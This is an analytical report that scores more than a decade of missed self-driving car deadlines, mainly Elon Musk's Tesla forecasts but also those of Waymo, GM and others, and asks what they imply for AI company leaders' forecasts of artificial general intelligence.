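# What missed self-driving deadlines teach about AI developers forecasting their own capabilities

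## Background: the driverless-car forecasts and the AI forecasts compared with them

A self-driving car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself. Companies have worked on such cars since the late 2000s, and for more than a decade their leaders have told the public when the cars would be ready. Most of those dates passed before the cars were ready. The leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI systems now make the same kind of forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. People compare the two records to decide what to believe when a company leader says that a capability will arrive by a certain date.

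Two forecasts from 2025 show the similarity. In July of that year Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, told investors that the company would probably offer autonomous ride-hailing to about half the US population by the end of the year. Almost a year later, Tesla's whole robotaxi fleet had 59 vehicles in three Texas cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla robotaxis stall as Musk’s self-driving hype hits real-world traffic*. In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic avoids the term AGI, but it described something at least as demanding, systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Both companies were trying to build what they were forecasting, knew things that outsiders did not, and named a date no more than about two years away. Musk's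 forecast is easier for an outsider to check, because a vehicle register and a map of the service area are enough to settle it. Anthropic's has no agreed resolution criteria, which are conditions set in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true.

The AI forecasts come mainly from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and, again, Musk, who also runs an AI company. Investors use the predicted dates to decide how much to spend on data centers, governments to decide how soon they need rules, and workers to decide what to train for, so a badly wrong date is harmful whether it is too early or too late.

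### What counts as driverless

A fair amount of the argument over whether the car forecasts came true is about definitions. Most of the industry uses a scale published by SAE International, a society of engineers. The scale runs from 0 to 5 and is based on how much of the driving is left to the human.

| SAE level | What the car does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
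| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road the whole time | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3 | Drives itself in set conditions | Takes over when the car asks | A traffic-jam system on a highway |
| 4 | Drives itself within set limits, and stops safely if something fails | Nothing, within those limits | A Waymo taxi |
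| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing | None on sale |

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system, though its name could suggest Level 5 to a buyer. Tesla warns in a footnote to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that the product requires active driver supervision and does not make the vehicle autonomous. In supervised driving like this, the person who switches the system on is still the driver and still has to watch for hazards, such as a child stepping off the curb. In unsupervised driving, no human, in the car or elsewhere, has to watch the road continuously, so the car can arrive empty and its passenger can sit in the back and answer email.

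The words "or elsewhere" matter because robotaxi companies use remote staff. Tesla employees in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area can support and operate the cars remotely, and the Los Angeles Times counted two low-speed crashes while they were doing so. A ride is still unsupervised if a remote worker occasionally frees a stuck car, but not if one watches the whole trip on a screen. Tesla uses a looser test for its published mileage, based on whether a safety monitor is in the vehicle.

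Even the looser test excludes most of Tesla's robotaxi miles. Paying customers had traveled 2.5 million miles in the robotaxis by July 2026, and The Standard's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reported that 380,000 of those miles, or about 15 percent, were without a monitor in the car. None of the Bay Area rides qualify. Tesla offers them through the same app, but a human drives every car with the help of Level 2 software, which the company's senior regulatory counsel told California officials is not designed to work without a human monitoring it. A count of "Tesla robotaxi cities" can therefore include a city with no driverless cars.

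"Level 4" cars drive themselves only within certain limits, and the main one is usually the boundary of a service area. As of October, for example, Tesla's Miami zone covered mainly West Miami and a strip toward Doral and Sweetwater, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, which relays reporting by the trade site Electrek. A resident of West Miami could take a Tesla robotaxi to a nearby shop but not to an office downtown. The cars also kept mostly to slower roads and avoided highways.

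A service of this kind is a real achievement, but it is not what many people pictured when they heard that cars would soon drive themselves. Before the Austin launch in 2025, Musk described Tesla's technology as a general solution that would work anywhere, and contrasted it with the city-by-city approach of Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. A year later, according to The Standard, his executives were explaining to analysts why Tesla was also expanding city by city.

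### Forecasts, targets and promises

News reports often fail to distinguish between leaders' forecasts, targets and promises. A forecast is what the speaker expects to happen by a date. A target is what the speaker is aiming for, which may be more than they expect to achieve. A promise is a commitment to deliver. Tesla's earnings call of October 21, 2026, and the news around it contain an example of each.

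Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI work, forecast that the first customers' cars would join the robotaxi network around the second quarter of 2027. If they have not joined by the end of June 2027, he was wrong. Lars Moravy, the vice president for vehicle engineering, gave a target. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* reports that he said Tesla was trying to deliver its two-seat Cybercab to customers before the end of 2026. If no customer has one by then, he will have missed his target, but that will not show that he believed anything false. Tesla had also made an earlier promise when it sold Full Self-Driving to customers whose cars carry an older onboard computer, known as HW3. It has since told them that this computer cannot run the unsupervised version. Because they paid, they have a grievance that someone who only read a forecast does not.

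On the same call, Elluswamy also made a remark that fits none of these kinds. He said that Tesla saw a clear path to scaling to millions of vehicles in the coming months, wherever regulators allow it. The headline of ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026) presented this as a plan to have millions of robotaxis within months, although the article itself notes that he gave no timetable and named no markets. Nobody will ever be able to score the remark, because seeing a path is not the same as expecting to reach the end of it.

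It is often unclear whether a statement was a forecast or a target, and the speaker may not have decided. The distinction still matters when judging whether a leader was right. Counting every missed target as a failed forecast is unfair to the speaker, but calling a confident forecast "only a target" after the date has passed is unfair to everyone who relied on it.

### Where driverless cars stand in December 2026

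Tesla runs cars without a human monitor on board in eight metropolitan areas: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Fort Worth and San Antonio were added in November, so accounts of the October call list six. Since mid-November the service has run 24 hours a day in all eight.

Tesla's driverless fleet is small but has grown fast. Texas now requires companies to register their driverless vehicles, and by October 21 the state's records showed 449 Cybercabs and 362 Model Ys authorized to run without a driver, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026). The total of 811 was up from 59 in the early summer and about 420 at the start of September. The register doesn't show how many of these cars are on the road on a given day, and it doesn't cover Florida.

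Tesla's third-quarter report gives nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September, as summarized, with page references, in Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026). A figure of more than 3.3 million miles also appeared in October. It may be a kilometer figure mislabeled as miles, since 2 million miles is about 3.2 million kilometers and Tesla Mag prints both numbers side by side. But it could also be a genuine later count. Tesla had disclosed 380,000 miles in late July and 1 million on September 3, a milestone covered in Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*. With the September total, those disclosures imply that weekly mileage was growing by something like 20 percent a week, and three more weeks at that pace would have brought the total to roughly 3.3 million by the day of the October call. No public information settles which explanation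 is right, so the figure in Tesla's own report is the safer one to use.

Most of the early forecasts were about customers' own cars, none of which are yet allowed to drive unsupervised. Under the plan for the second quarter of 2027, owners will be able to add their cars to a network that Tesla manages, but the cars will drive themselves only inside the robotaxi zones, according to UA.News. Musk had earlier predicted this step for 2026 (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn’t directly own*). Elluswamy conceded in October that the main obstacles were still technical, though he thought that they might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027. His admission is a reason for caution when a company blames regulators for a delay.

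Waymo is much further along. It counted 10 commercial metropolitan areas in its February post *Ready to Ride* (2026). By September 2 it had reached 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In October, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the number at 15, and Waymo said it completes more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

That is Waymo's own claim, but part of it can be checked against the ride data that California's utilities regulator collects from robotaxi operators. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. California would then account for about 70% of the rides Waymo claims, which is plausible because several of its largest markets are there. Hubbard also found that Waymo's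 cars now drive nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger, so although the cars work, it is less clear whether they make a good business.

Like Tesla, Waymo operates only inside mapped zones, and it opens new cities by inviting riders in batches. But it has far more experience, having driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March 2026, when Tesla had driven fewer than half a million.

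Any lesson from this history has to account for both the missed dates and the eventual arrival of driverless taxis. In April 2019 Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by 2020, but in the autumn of 2026 the Texas register listed about 800. Yet people in more than a dozen American cities can now hail a car with nobody at the wheel. Anyone who took the dates at face value would have been wrong by years. Anyone who decided after the fourth or fifth missed deadline that driverless cars were a fantasy would also have been wrong, though that conclusion would have looked sensible for most of the decade. Most of today's driverless rides come from Waymo rather than Tesla, whose chief executive made the best-known forecasts, which complicates any simple rule about trusting or ignoring company leaders.

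## Scoring Tesla's dated forecasts

Musk has been giving dates for self-driving Teslas since at least 2013. To score these forecasts, an outsider first has to decide what each one meant. Most of Musk's phrases can be read as either a weaker or a stronger claim, and a defender can switch to the weaker reading once the deadline has passed.

### What the words have to mean

"Complete autonomy" has a fairly clear meaning. Musk told Fortune in December 2015 that Tesla would have it in approximately two years, as Korosec reported in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (2015). He called it "level 4," with a lower chance of an accident than a human driver has. Korosec's article used an older federal scale, not the SAE one, and its top level was 4, where the car handled the entire trip by itself. She described a vehicle for any road and any conditions, so the nearest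 modern equivalent is SAE Level 5. A taxi that works in part of Austin falls well short of that.

In June 2016 Musk called autonomous driving "a basically solved problem" and said complete autonomy was less than two years away. The date can be checked, but "basically solved" is too vague to score without a more specific test. One way to test it is to ask whether Tesla already had the parts it needed. Musk had told Korosec that it did, and that the remaining work was refinement. If he was right, better software should have enabled the cars of that period to drive themselves. They never did, and Tesla has since told owners that even HW3, a later onboard computer, can't run the unsupervised version. By that test, the problem was not solved in 2016.

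Unsupervised driving is the fair test of Musk's "feature complete" forecast because of how he defined the term in February 2019. He said the car would find its owner in a parking lot and drive all the way to the destination "without an intervention," and that he was certain it would do so that year. A car that can be relied on to need no intervention doesn't need a supervisor. In software, the term means that a program has all its planned functions, even if some of them work badly. By that looser definition, a car that attempts every part of a trip while its driver watches could qualify, and Tesla arguably had one in October 2020, when it released a test version of Full Self-Driving to a small group of customers.

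This report counts a car as a robotaxi only if it carries paying passengers without human supervision, which rules out Tesla's Bay Area cars. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. That forecast fails, even on the generous reading that he meant a million cars that could become robotaxis after a software update, because the update didn't arrive in 2020 either.

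Some of the best-known dates were only targets. In October 2016 Musk said that his goal was a hands-free drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and that he felt pretty good about it. It would be unfair to score that as a forecast. By the following April he was saying that Tesla "should be able to" do it in November or December, which is closer to a forecast. His July 2025 statement about half the US population is harder to classify. He said that Tesla would "probably" have the service in place by year-end, then called this "at least our goal subject to regulatory approvals." It counts here as a forecast because he first said what he thought would happen.

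### Whether regulators were to blame

Phrases like "subject to regulatory approval" are reasonable in principle, since a company doesn't control its regulators. But they should excuse a missed deadline only if a regulator caused the delay. In that case, the company would have asked for permission, and its product would already work in places that require little or none.

Regulatory delay doesn't excuse the 2015 forecast, because Musk dated the technology and the approval separately. He gave Tesla two years to build the car, allowed regulators about one more, and said that some jurisdictions might take five years or longer. Tesla had not built the car when its two years ended.

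California is the best place to test the excuse for Tesla's later missed forecasts. On an October 2024 earnings call, Musk said he would be "shocked" if Tesla didn't win approval there in 2025, though he added that the company didn't totally control the outcome. Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) compared that statement with state records. Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, and had logged 562 miles in total since 2016. It held only the entry-level permit, which requires a safety driver, and a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it hadn't applied for any further permits.

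Other companies were using the same process. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports that permit holders together drove more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025. Waymo had logged more than 13 million before it received permission in 2023 to charge for driverless rides. Draft rules would require a company to drive at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it could apply to test without one. Tesla's lifetime total is about 1 percent of that minimum.

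In comments to the DMV, Tesla questioned whether companies should have to test on California roads or drive a minimum number of miles. It was also still developing the software elsewhere, even though California's records show a zero. But a company that thinks a requirement is pointless still has to meet it or get it changed, and it can't expect approval within a year if it has done neither. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the DMV, told Reuters that "regulators are ready, and they are not."

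The evidence from Texas, where Tesla has faced few rules, is similar. The fleet there was tiny a year after launch. In April 2026, Musk attributed the limits on a wider rollout to "convenience issues" with cars that get stuck because Tesla programmed them for maximum safety, the Los Angeles Times reported. He said some were "scared to cross railroads" and others circled endlessly when construction blocked the way. Tesla had also obtained test permits in Arizona and Nevada in 2025 but hadn't launched in either state by June 2026.

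The excuse later gained some force in Nevada. Tesla asked the state for permission to run up to 5,000 robotaxis in Las Vegas. Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* that the regulator allowed 10, with a 45 mph speed cap and no airport pickups. If Musk had forecast thousands of cars in Las Vegas by the end of 2026, the fair score would be "void," since nobody could know whether Tesla would have managed it without the limit. But the decision came in August 2026, so it can't explain anything Tesla failed to do in 2025, and it affects only one city.

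### The Austin launch

In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla would launch "unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin in June." The service opened on June 22 with about ten cars, and only invited passengers could ride. Nobody sat behind the wheel, but a Tesla employee rode in the front passenger seat with a button that could stop the car.

On a loose reading, Tesla's forecast of a paid service in Austin in June came true with a week to spare. People who had expected no service, based on the previous ten years, were wrong.

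On a strict reading, the forecast was a miss because the rides were not unsupervised. The hard part of self-driving is removing the person who is ready to step in, and Tesla had only moved that person to the passenger seat. Rides without a monitor began in January 2026, seven months after the deadline, and even then they were rare. One Tesla enthusiast quoted by the Los Angeles Times needed 58 robotaxis before he got one without a monitor, and when a Bloomberg reporter took ten rides that spring, three still had monitors. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without them. If the forecast meant that an ordinary customer could count on an unsupervised ride, it came true about 14 months late.

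Seven months is the fairer figure, since Musk forecast a launch and the first rides without a monitor were a kind of launch. In September 2025 he then forecast that there should be no safety driver by the end of the year. That forecast missed by weeks if a few cars without monitors are enough, and by about eight months if he meant all of them.

Tesla met the June date by launching something smaller than it had forecast, and this could easily happen again before the end of 2026. In July 2025 Musk said that owners would "confidently" be able to add their cars to Tesla's fleet, and take them out again, in 2026. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company has since put this off until around the second quarter of 2027. But on November 16 Musk wrote that trials with owners' cars "may" start in December (IBTimes UK, *'Coming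 Soon'*, 2026). If Tesla enrolls a few hand-picked owners in late December, some people will call the forecast a success. A sensible criterion to fix now is that an ordinary owner of an eligible car in one of the open cities can add it to the network by December 31.

### Twelve forecasts

The forecasts below use the strict readings, except where the outcome column gives both. Lead time is the number of months from the statement to the deadline. Slip is the number of months from the deadline to the event, and a plus sign means the event hadn't happened by December 2026.

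| Made | Forecast | Deadline | Lead time | Outcome | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2015 | Complete autonomy | Dec 2017 | 24 | Missed | 108+ |
| May 2017 | Drivers can sleep at the wheel | May 2019 | 24 | Missed | 91+ |
| Feb 2019 | "Feature complete," no interventions | Dec 2019 | 10 | Missed | 84+ |
| Apr 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | Dec 2020 | 20 | Missed | 72+ |
| Jul 2020 | Basic functions of Level 5 complete | Dec 2020 | 5 | Missed | 72+ |
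| Jan 2021 | The car drives itself more reliably than a human | Dec 2021 | 11 | Missed | 60+ |
| Jul 2023 | Full self-driving, "maybe" Level 4 or 5 | Dec 2023 | 5 | Missed; Level 4 in part of Austin from Jan 2026 | 25 |
| Oct 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | Dec 2025 | 14 | Missed; Texas a month late, California still waiting | 12+ |
| Jan 2025 | Paid unsupervised service in Austin | Jun 2025 | 5 | Loose reading: met. Strict reading: missed | 0 or 7 |
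| Jul 2025 | Ride-hailing for about half the US population | Dec 2025 | 5 | Missed | 12+ |
| Jul 2025 | Owners can add their cars to the fleet | Dec 2026 | 17 | Open, unlikely | – |
| Jan 2026 | Driverless cars in a quarter to half of the US | Dec 2026 | 11 | Open, almost certainly a miss | – |

The California half of the October 2024 forecast is the easiest to check because, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, the Bay Area cars still had human supervision in mid-November 2026.

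Tesla's expansion plans were too small to meet the July 2025 forecast about half the population. Musk named California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida as the next states. Together with Texas, they are home to roughly 105 million people, less than a third of the country, so Tesla would have fallen well short even if it had covered all five by December. Three months later Musk made a much more modest forecast of 500 or more cars in the Austin area by the end of the year, and Tesla missed that too. The following June, its fleet for all of Texas was 59 cars.

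In January 2026, Musk said that by year-end, if regulators agreed, Tesla would probably have driverless cars in a quarter to half of the country, and in dozens of major cities. With a few weeks left, it has them in eight cities in two states. About 34 million people, a tenth of the US population, live in the metropolitan areas around those cities, and many of them live outside the service zones. Counting every resident of Texas and Florida would raise the share to only about 16 percent. Tesla also hasn't been adding cities fast enough to close the gap. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) noted that Fort Worth, which joined on November 2, was the first addition since Orlando and Tampa in late July. Even Waymo, with more than 4,000 driverless vehicles, was in only 15 US markets in early October, according to a CNBC story carried in Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas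 Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026).

Tesla's driverless fleet is growing, though. Tesla had 42 vehicles on the Texas register of driverless cars when the state first published it in late May, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). By November 17 it had 1,507, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). That is a 36-fold increase in six months, but still less than a thousandth of what Musk forecast in April 2025, when he predicted "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" in the second half of 2026.

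How sure Musk sounded made little difference to whether his forecasts came true. In February 2019 he said that his forecast was "not a question mark," and two months later he said the million robotaxis were coming "for sure." In July 2023 he made another forecast but admitted that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again. All three forecasts missed, so giving more weight to the confident ones would not have helped.

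### Hit rate, slip and the moving deadline

Ten of the twelve deadlines have passed. On the strict readings, none of those ten forecasts came true on time, and on the loose reading of the Austin launch, one did, so the hit rate is 0 or 10 percent. This rate is easy to understand, but it counts a near miss the same as a forecast that was far off. The Austin service and the million robotaxis both count as failures on the strict reading, though anyone who acted on the Austin date lost a few months, compared with years for the robotaxi date.

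Slip measures that difference. Across the ten forecasts, using the strict figure for Austin, the median slip is at least 66 months, against a median lead time of 10.5 months. The true median can only be higher, because most of the forecasts are still unmet. Slip is a poor guide to whether a forecaster is improving, because recent forecasts have had less time to run late. A forecast that expired in December 2025, for example, can't yet be more than a year late. The Austin forecast is a fairer sign of progress because its slip has ended. It concerned one city and one month, and it missed by much less than the broader forecasts did.

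The third measure is how far the deadline moves as time passes:

ratio = months the deadline moved ÷ months between the two forecasts

The score is the number of months a deadline moved divided by the number of months between the two forecasts. A forecaster who sticks to the same date scores 0, and one whose goal is always two years away scores 1. In December 2015, Musk forecast complete autonomy by December 2017. In January 2026, he forecast fully autonomous cars across a large part of the country by December 2026. The deadline moved 108 months in the 121 months between the two statements, for a score of 0.89. Over those ten years, the forecast wait shrank by 13 months, from 24 to 11.

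The two goals are not identical. The 2015 car was supposed to drive anywhere, while the 2026 forecast allowed for service limited to certain places. Because the later goal is easier, 0.89 probably understates how far the original one has receded. Using a different recent forecast changes little. If the end point is the plan from October 2026 for customers' own cars, with a deadline of June 2027, then 130 months passed and the deadline moved by 114, for a ratio of 0.88. (That date came from Elluswamy, so it measures the company more than Musk.)

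The choice of starting point matters a lot more. Korosec noted that 15 months before the 2015 interview, Musk had said the technology was five or six years off, which meant late 2019 or 2020. Between the two forecasts, his deadline moved around two years earlier, so the ratio for that period is negative. Starting the ten-year calculation from the 2014 forecast instead gives a ratio between 0.55 and 0.64. That more cautious forecast was also wrong by years, but by less, and a critic who starts counting in December 2015 has picked one of the least favorable starting dates for Musk. Anyone who uses this measure should try more than one starting date.

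The ratio's one advantage over hit rate and slip is that it requires only the speaker's own statements. An outsider can calculate it before any deadline passes, so it also works for AGI forecasts that haven't come due. But it describes the forecaster's habits and reveals little about the technology. If Musk's lead time kept shrinking at its average rate since 2015, it would reach zero in the middle of 2034, but that is no reason to expect Teslas to drive themselves then.

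### Musk's other forecasts about Tesla

The missed deadlines could have little to do with self-driving, since Musk is known for being late with everything. If his forecasts about factories and trucks failed just as badly, the self-driving record would mostly be evidence of his optimism.

Hudson Labs (2026), a company that sells research tools to investors, published a list of 151 predictions that Musk made about Tesla, with deadlines and outcomes. He made the first 47 between February 2019 and January 2022, and nearly all of their deadlines have passed. Eleven are about autonomy or robotaxis. Of the other 36, two have deadlines around 2030 and one can't be settled from public figures, which leaves 33 to score.

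| | Came true on time | Came true late | Had not come true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and robotaxis | 1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Everything else | 7 | 12 | 14 | 33 |

Musk's forecasts were right 9 percent of the time for autonomy and 21 percent of the time for everything else, a gap that could easily be chance. If the eight successes were distributed at random among the 44 forecasts, the autonomy group would get one or none about a third of the time. The single autonomy success was also modest, since it predicted a software release only eight days ahead, which mostly requires knowing the company's own schedule. On October 12, 2020, Musk said that a limited beta of Full Self-Driving would come out on October 20, and it did.

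Twelve of the 26 other missed forecasts eventually came true, ten of them within about seven months of the deadline. Deliveries of the redesigned Model S started ten days late. The factories in Berlin and Texas began deliveries about three months after the end of the year Musk had named, and Tesla's insurance was also about three months late. The two longest delays were for the Cybertruck, which was nearly two years late, and for the Model Y becoming the world's best-selling vehicle, which happened a year later than Musk had said. Some of the forecasts that never came true were also close. Musk had said Tesla would comfortably pass 500,000 deliveries in 2020, and it delivered 499,550 vehicles.

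Including forecasts that came true late, 2 of the 11 on autonomy came true, compared with 19 of the 33 on other subjects. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in forty. The autonomy forecast that came true late was that Tesla could have robotaxis in some markets in 2021. Hudson Labs says this happened in June 2025, three and a half years late. An investor who added half a year to Musk's dates for factories and products would therefore often have been about right, but a similar adjustment would not have helped with self-driving.

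These counts depend on Hudson Labs' judgments, which aren't all consistent. Where its summaries can be compared with Musk's words, they are mostly fair. The entry on a million robotaxis leaves out his remark that approval wouldn't come everywhere, but he did say a million "for sure." Its standards for success are less consistent. Hudson Labs strictly requires unsupervised driving for "feature complete" but leniently counts the Austin launch, which had safety monitors, as the arrival of robotaxis. Using January 2026 as the arrival date instead would lengthen that delay from 42 months to 49. Hudson Labs also dates the start of Cybertruck production to the first customer deliveries, which overstates that delay.

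Repetition is a bigger problem. The 47 entries include three forecasts of the same battery event, each counted as a separate miss, and a tweet about 2019 production that Musk corrected within hours. Merging the obvious repeats and dropping the corrected tweet reduces the 33 forecasts outside the autonomy group to 27 and raises their hit rate to 26 percent. The same approach reduces the autonomy group to about eight. Even those eight are far from independent, because most of them depended on Tesla's software being able to drive without a supervisor, and until it could, they were bound to fail together. The group's original ten misses are therefore closer to one large error repeated annually than to ten separate errors. The one-in-forty figure assumes independent trials, so it overstates the strength of the evidence.

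People who compile lists like these also tend to pick famous statements, which are famous because they failed. The twelve forecasts scored earlier have the same bias, and they omit three that could count as hits. In August 2022, Musk said he was trying to get self-driving into wide release in the US by the end of the year. That November, Tesla opened the beta to every North American customer who had paid for it, though drivers still had to supervise it. In June 2025, he said a car would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by June 28, and by Tesla's account it did. In January 2026, he forecast that Cybercab production would start in April, and it did, though very slowly. Adding these three raises the hit rate from 0 to 15 percent on strict readings and from 10 to 31 percent on loose ones. All three were about a release or demonstration that Tesla could schedule itself, and none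 was more than about four months ahead.

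## Checking whether the whole self-driving field was wrong

Musk may be unusual, so his record alone can't show whether technology companies in general forecast badly. But leaders of many companies gave dates that were years too early, so the lesson isn't only to distrust him. A good number of people closer to the work didn't believe those dates. If the engineers and outside specialists had been as wrong as the executives, nobody's forecast would be worth much.

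### Dates from other companies

In November 2017 General Motors, which had bought the self-driving startup Cruise the year before, told investors that it planned to launch fleets of fully autonomous robotaxis in several dense cities in 2019. It expected deployment in "quarters, not years," according to The Star's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019* (2017). Its target was two years earlier than Ford's for a similar service, as Jenkins (2017) noted in *GM Wants to Bring an Uber-Like Self-Driving Car Service to Big Cities*.

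GM gave up the 2019 plan halfway through that year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) recounts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Cruise later ran the first regular driverless service in the center of a major American city, San Francisco, and then opened in others. But one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just hit, and GM suspended the service in late 2023. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to scale up (GM, 2024).

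Other companies' predicted dates were no more accurate. *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) and Gizmodo Australia list several from the same years.

| Company | Made | Forecast or plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan | 2013 | Several self-driving models ready to sell by 2020 | Missed; it sold driver assistance |
| Baidu | 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers by 2020 | Missed |
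| Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars within five years | Missed; gave up its own project in 2021 |
| Ford | By 2017 | Driverless ride service in 2021 | Missed; withdrew from its venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| GM | 2017 | Robotaxi fleets in several dense cities in 2019 | Missed; Cruise opened years late, then closed |
| Honda | 2017 | A Level 3 car on the market by 2020 | About three months late |
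| Waymo | By 2018 | Driverless taxi service in Phoenix by the end of 2018 | About 22 months late |

Honda came closest to meeting its forecast because it claimed the least. Its Level 3 car, which reached the market in March 2021, still has a human to fall back on, so Honda never had to solve the problem of driving without one, which the other companies failed to solve.

This list leans toward famous failures, as the Tesla one did. For a somewhat broader check, Brooks has kept a list of 20 forecasts by industry executives, copied from a web page in March 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none as met. He judges strictly and doesn't accept even Waymo's taxis as fully self-driving, so someone else might count one or two as met, but the record would still be terrible.

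Waymo, whose technology turned out to be the best, also missed its early deadlines. The service it opened in Phoenix at the end of 2018 covered only part of the city, took only approved riders and had safety drivers behind the wheel, according to the Star Tribune's *So where are all those driverless cars?*. In 2019 it began carrying a few hundred approved riders in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks (2020) objected that a remote employee was still monitoring every ride. Waymo offered driverless rides to the general public in October 2020.

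Waymo was much further off about scale. In March 2018 it said it would add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars to its fleet over the next few years, enough for about a million trips a day. In May 2025 it had 1,500 of them. In October 2026 it claimed half a million paid rides a week, or roughly 70,000 a day.

Waymo has been far more reliable about which cities it will open next. It promised two for 2025 and opened both. It promised five more for 2026, and all five had public riders by the end of February. Like Musk's few correct predictions, these were about launches a year or less away that the company could largely schedule itself. Demand and fleet growth are harder to schedule. Fine Day Radio reported in February that Waymo was aiming for a million paid rides a week by late 2026, and in October Waymo was at about half that.

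Musk was not alone in missing self-driving deadlines, but he was unusual in continuing to set them. Jim Hackett, then the head of Ford, admitted that the industry had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles." Daimler's chairman had said in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025, but in November 2019 the company's new chief executive, Ola Källenius, announced a "reality check." That same year, Musk forecast a million robotaxis. Some of the others have cleaner records only because they closed their self-driving units and had no more deadlines to miss.

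### The engineer who led Google's project

Chris Urmson is a useful case because he was both an engineer and the head of Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. In a 2015 talk reported by MyJoyOnline, he said his 11-year-old son would be due to take a driving test in about four and a half years, and that his team was determined to make the test unnecessary. The team missed this target, which was not quite a forecast but gave listeners reason to expect driverless cars by about the end of 2019.

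By 2019 Urmson was running Aurora, a self-driving startup, and he sounded very different. People often quote him as saying that driverless cars were 30 to 50 years away. In his essay *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks treated the figure as Urmson's date for cars that could drive anywhere.

Urmson's own forecast was less gloomy. In The Verge's *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars?* he expected small-scale deployments within five years, after which the technology would "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years." He gave Slate more detail that June, in an interview quoted on Slashdot. He said a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles would be on the road within five years, Americans would see them in a handful of cities in five to ten years, and they would spread across the whole country in 30 to 50.

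The near-term part of that forecast has held up well. Waymo opened to the public 18 months after the Verge interview, had cars in the low thousands about a year after Urmson's five-year window ended, and now operates in more than a handful of cities. But Urmson wasn't consistently cautious. A reader's comment on Brooks's essay collects his other statements, including one from March 2019 in which he expected tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within five years. That was too high by a factor of ten or more. An outsider could make Urmson look prescient or foolish by quoting only one of these interviews.

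### Christiano's bets

Executives' public statements are a poor guide to what people privately believed. Bets are a better guide, because a person who bets has something to lose. In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in 10 US cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, since almost everyone he talked to disagreed with him. He lost them in July 2023 and wrote an account of what he had got wrong (Christiano 2023).

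In April 2016 he put the probability at 60 percent. He lowered it to between 50 and 60 percent in mid-2017 and to less than 50 percent by 2018. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast. He bet mainly on the general grounds that seven years is a long time and people are too sure that current limitations will last.

When the deadline came, he thought only Phoenix clearly met the standard. He later decided that, given the evidence he had in 2016, he should have said 30 to 40 percent. He had given too little weight to how long things take, to how large a number 10 cities was, and to experts' knowledge of obstacles they can't easily put into words. But he also thought 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60. By the deadline, the technology and the rules were good enough to allow some deployment, and with slightly faster progress,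 or without the pandemic, many more cities could have met the standard in 2023.

Most people Christiano spoke to in technology and academia considered 50 percent too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He concluded that people who knew the subject had not generally been overoptimistic. He thought the only evidence of wild optimism was company valuations, vague headlines and "Elon Musk saying things."

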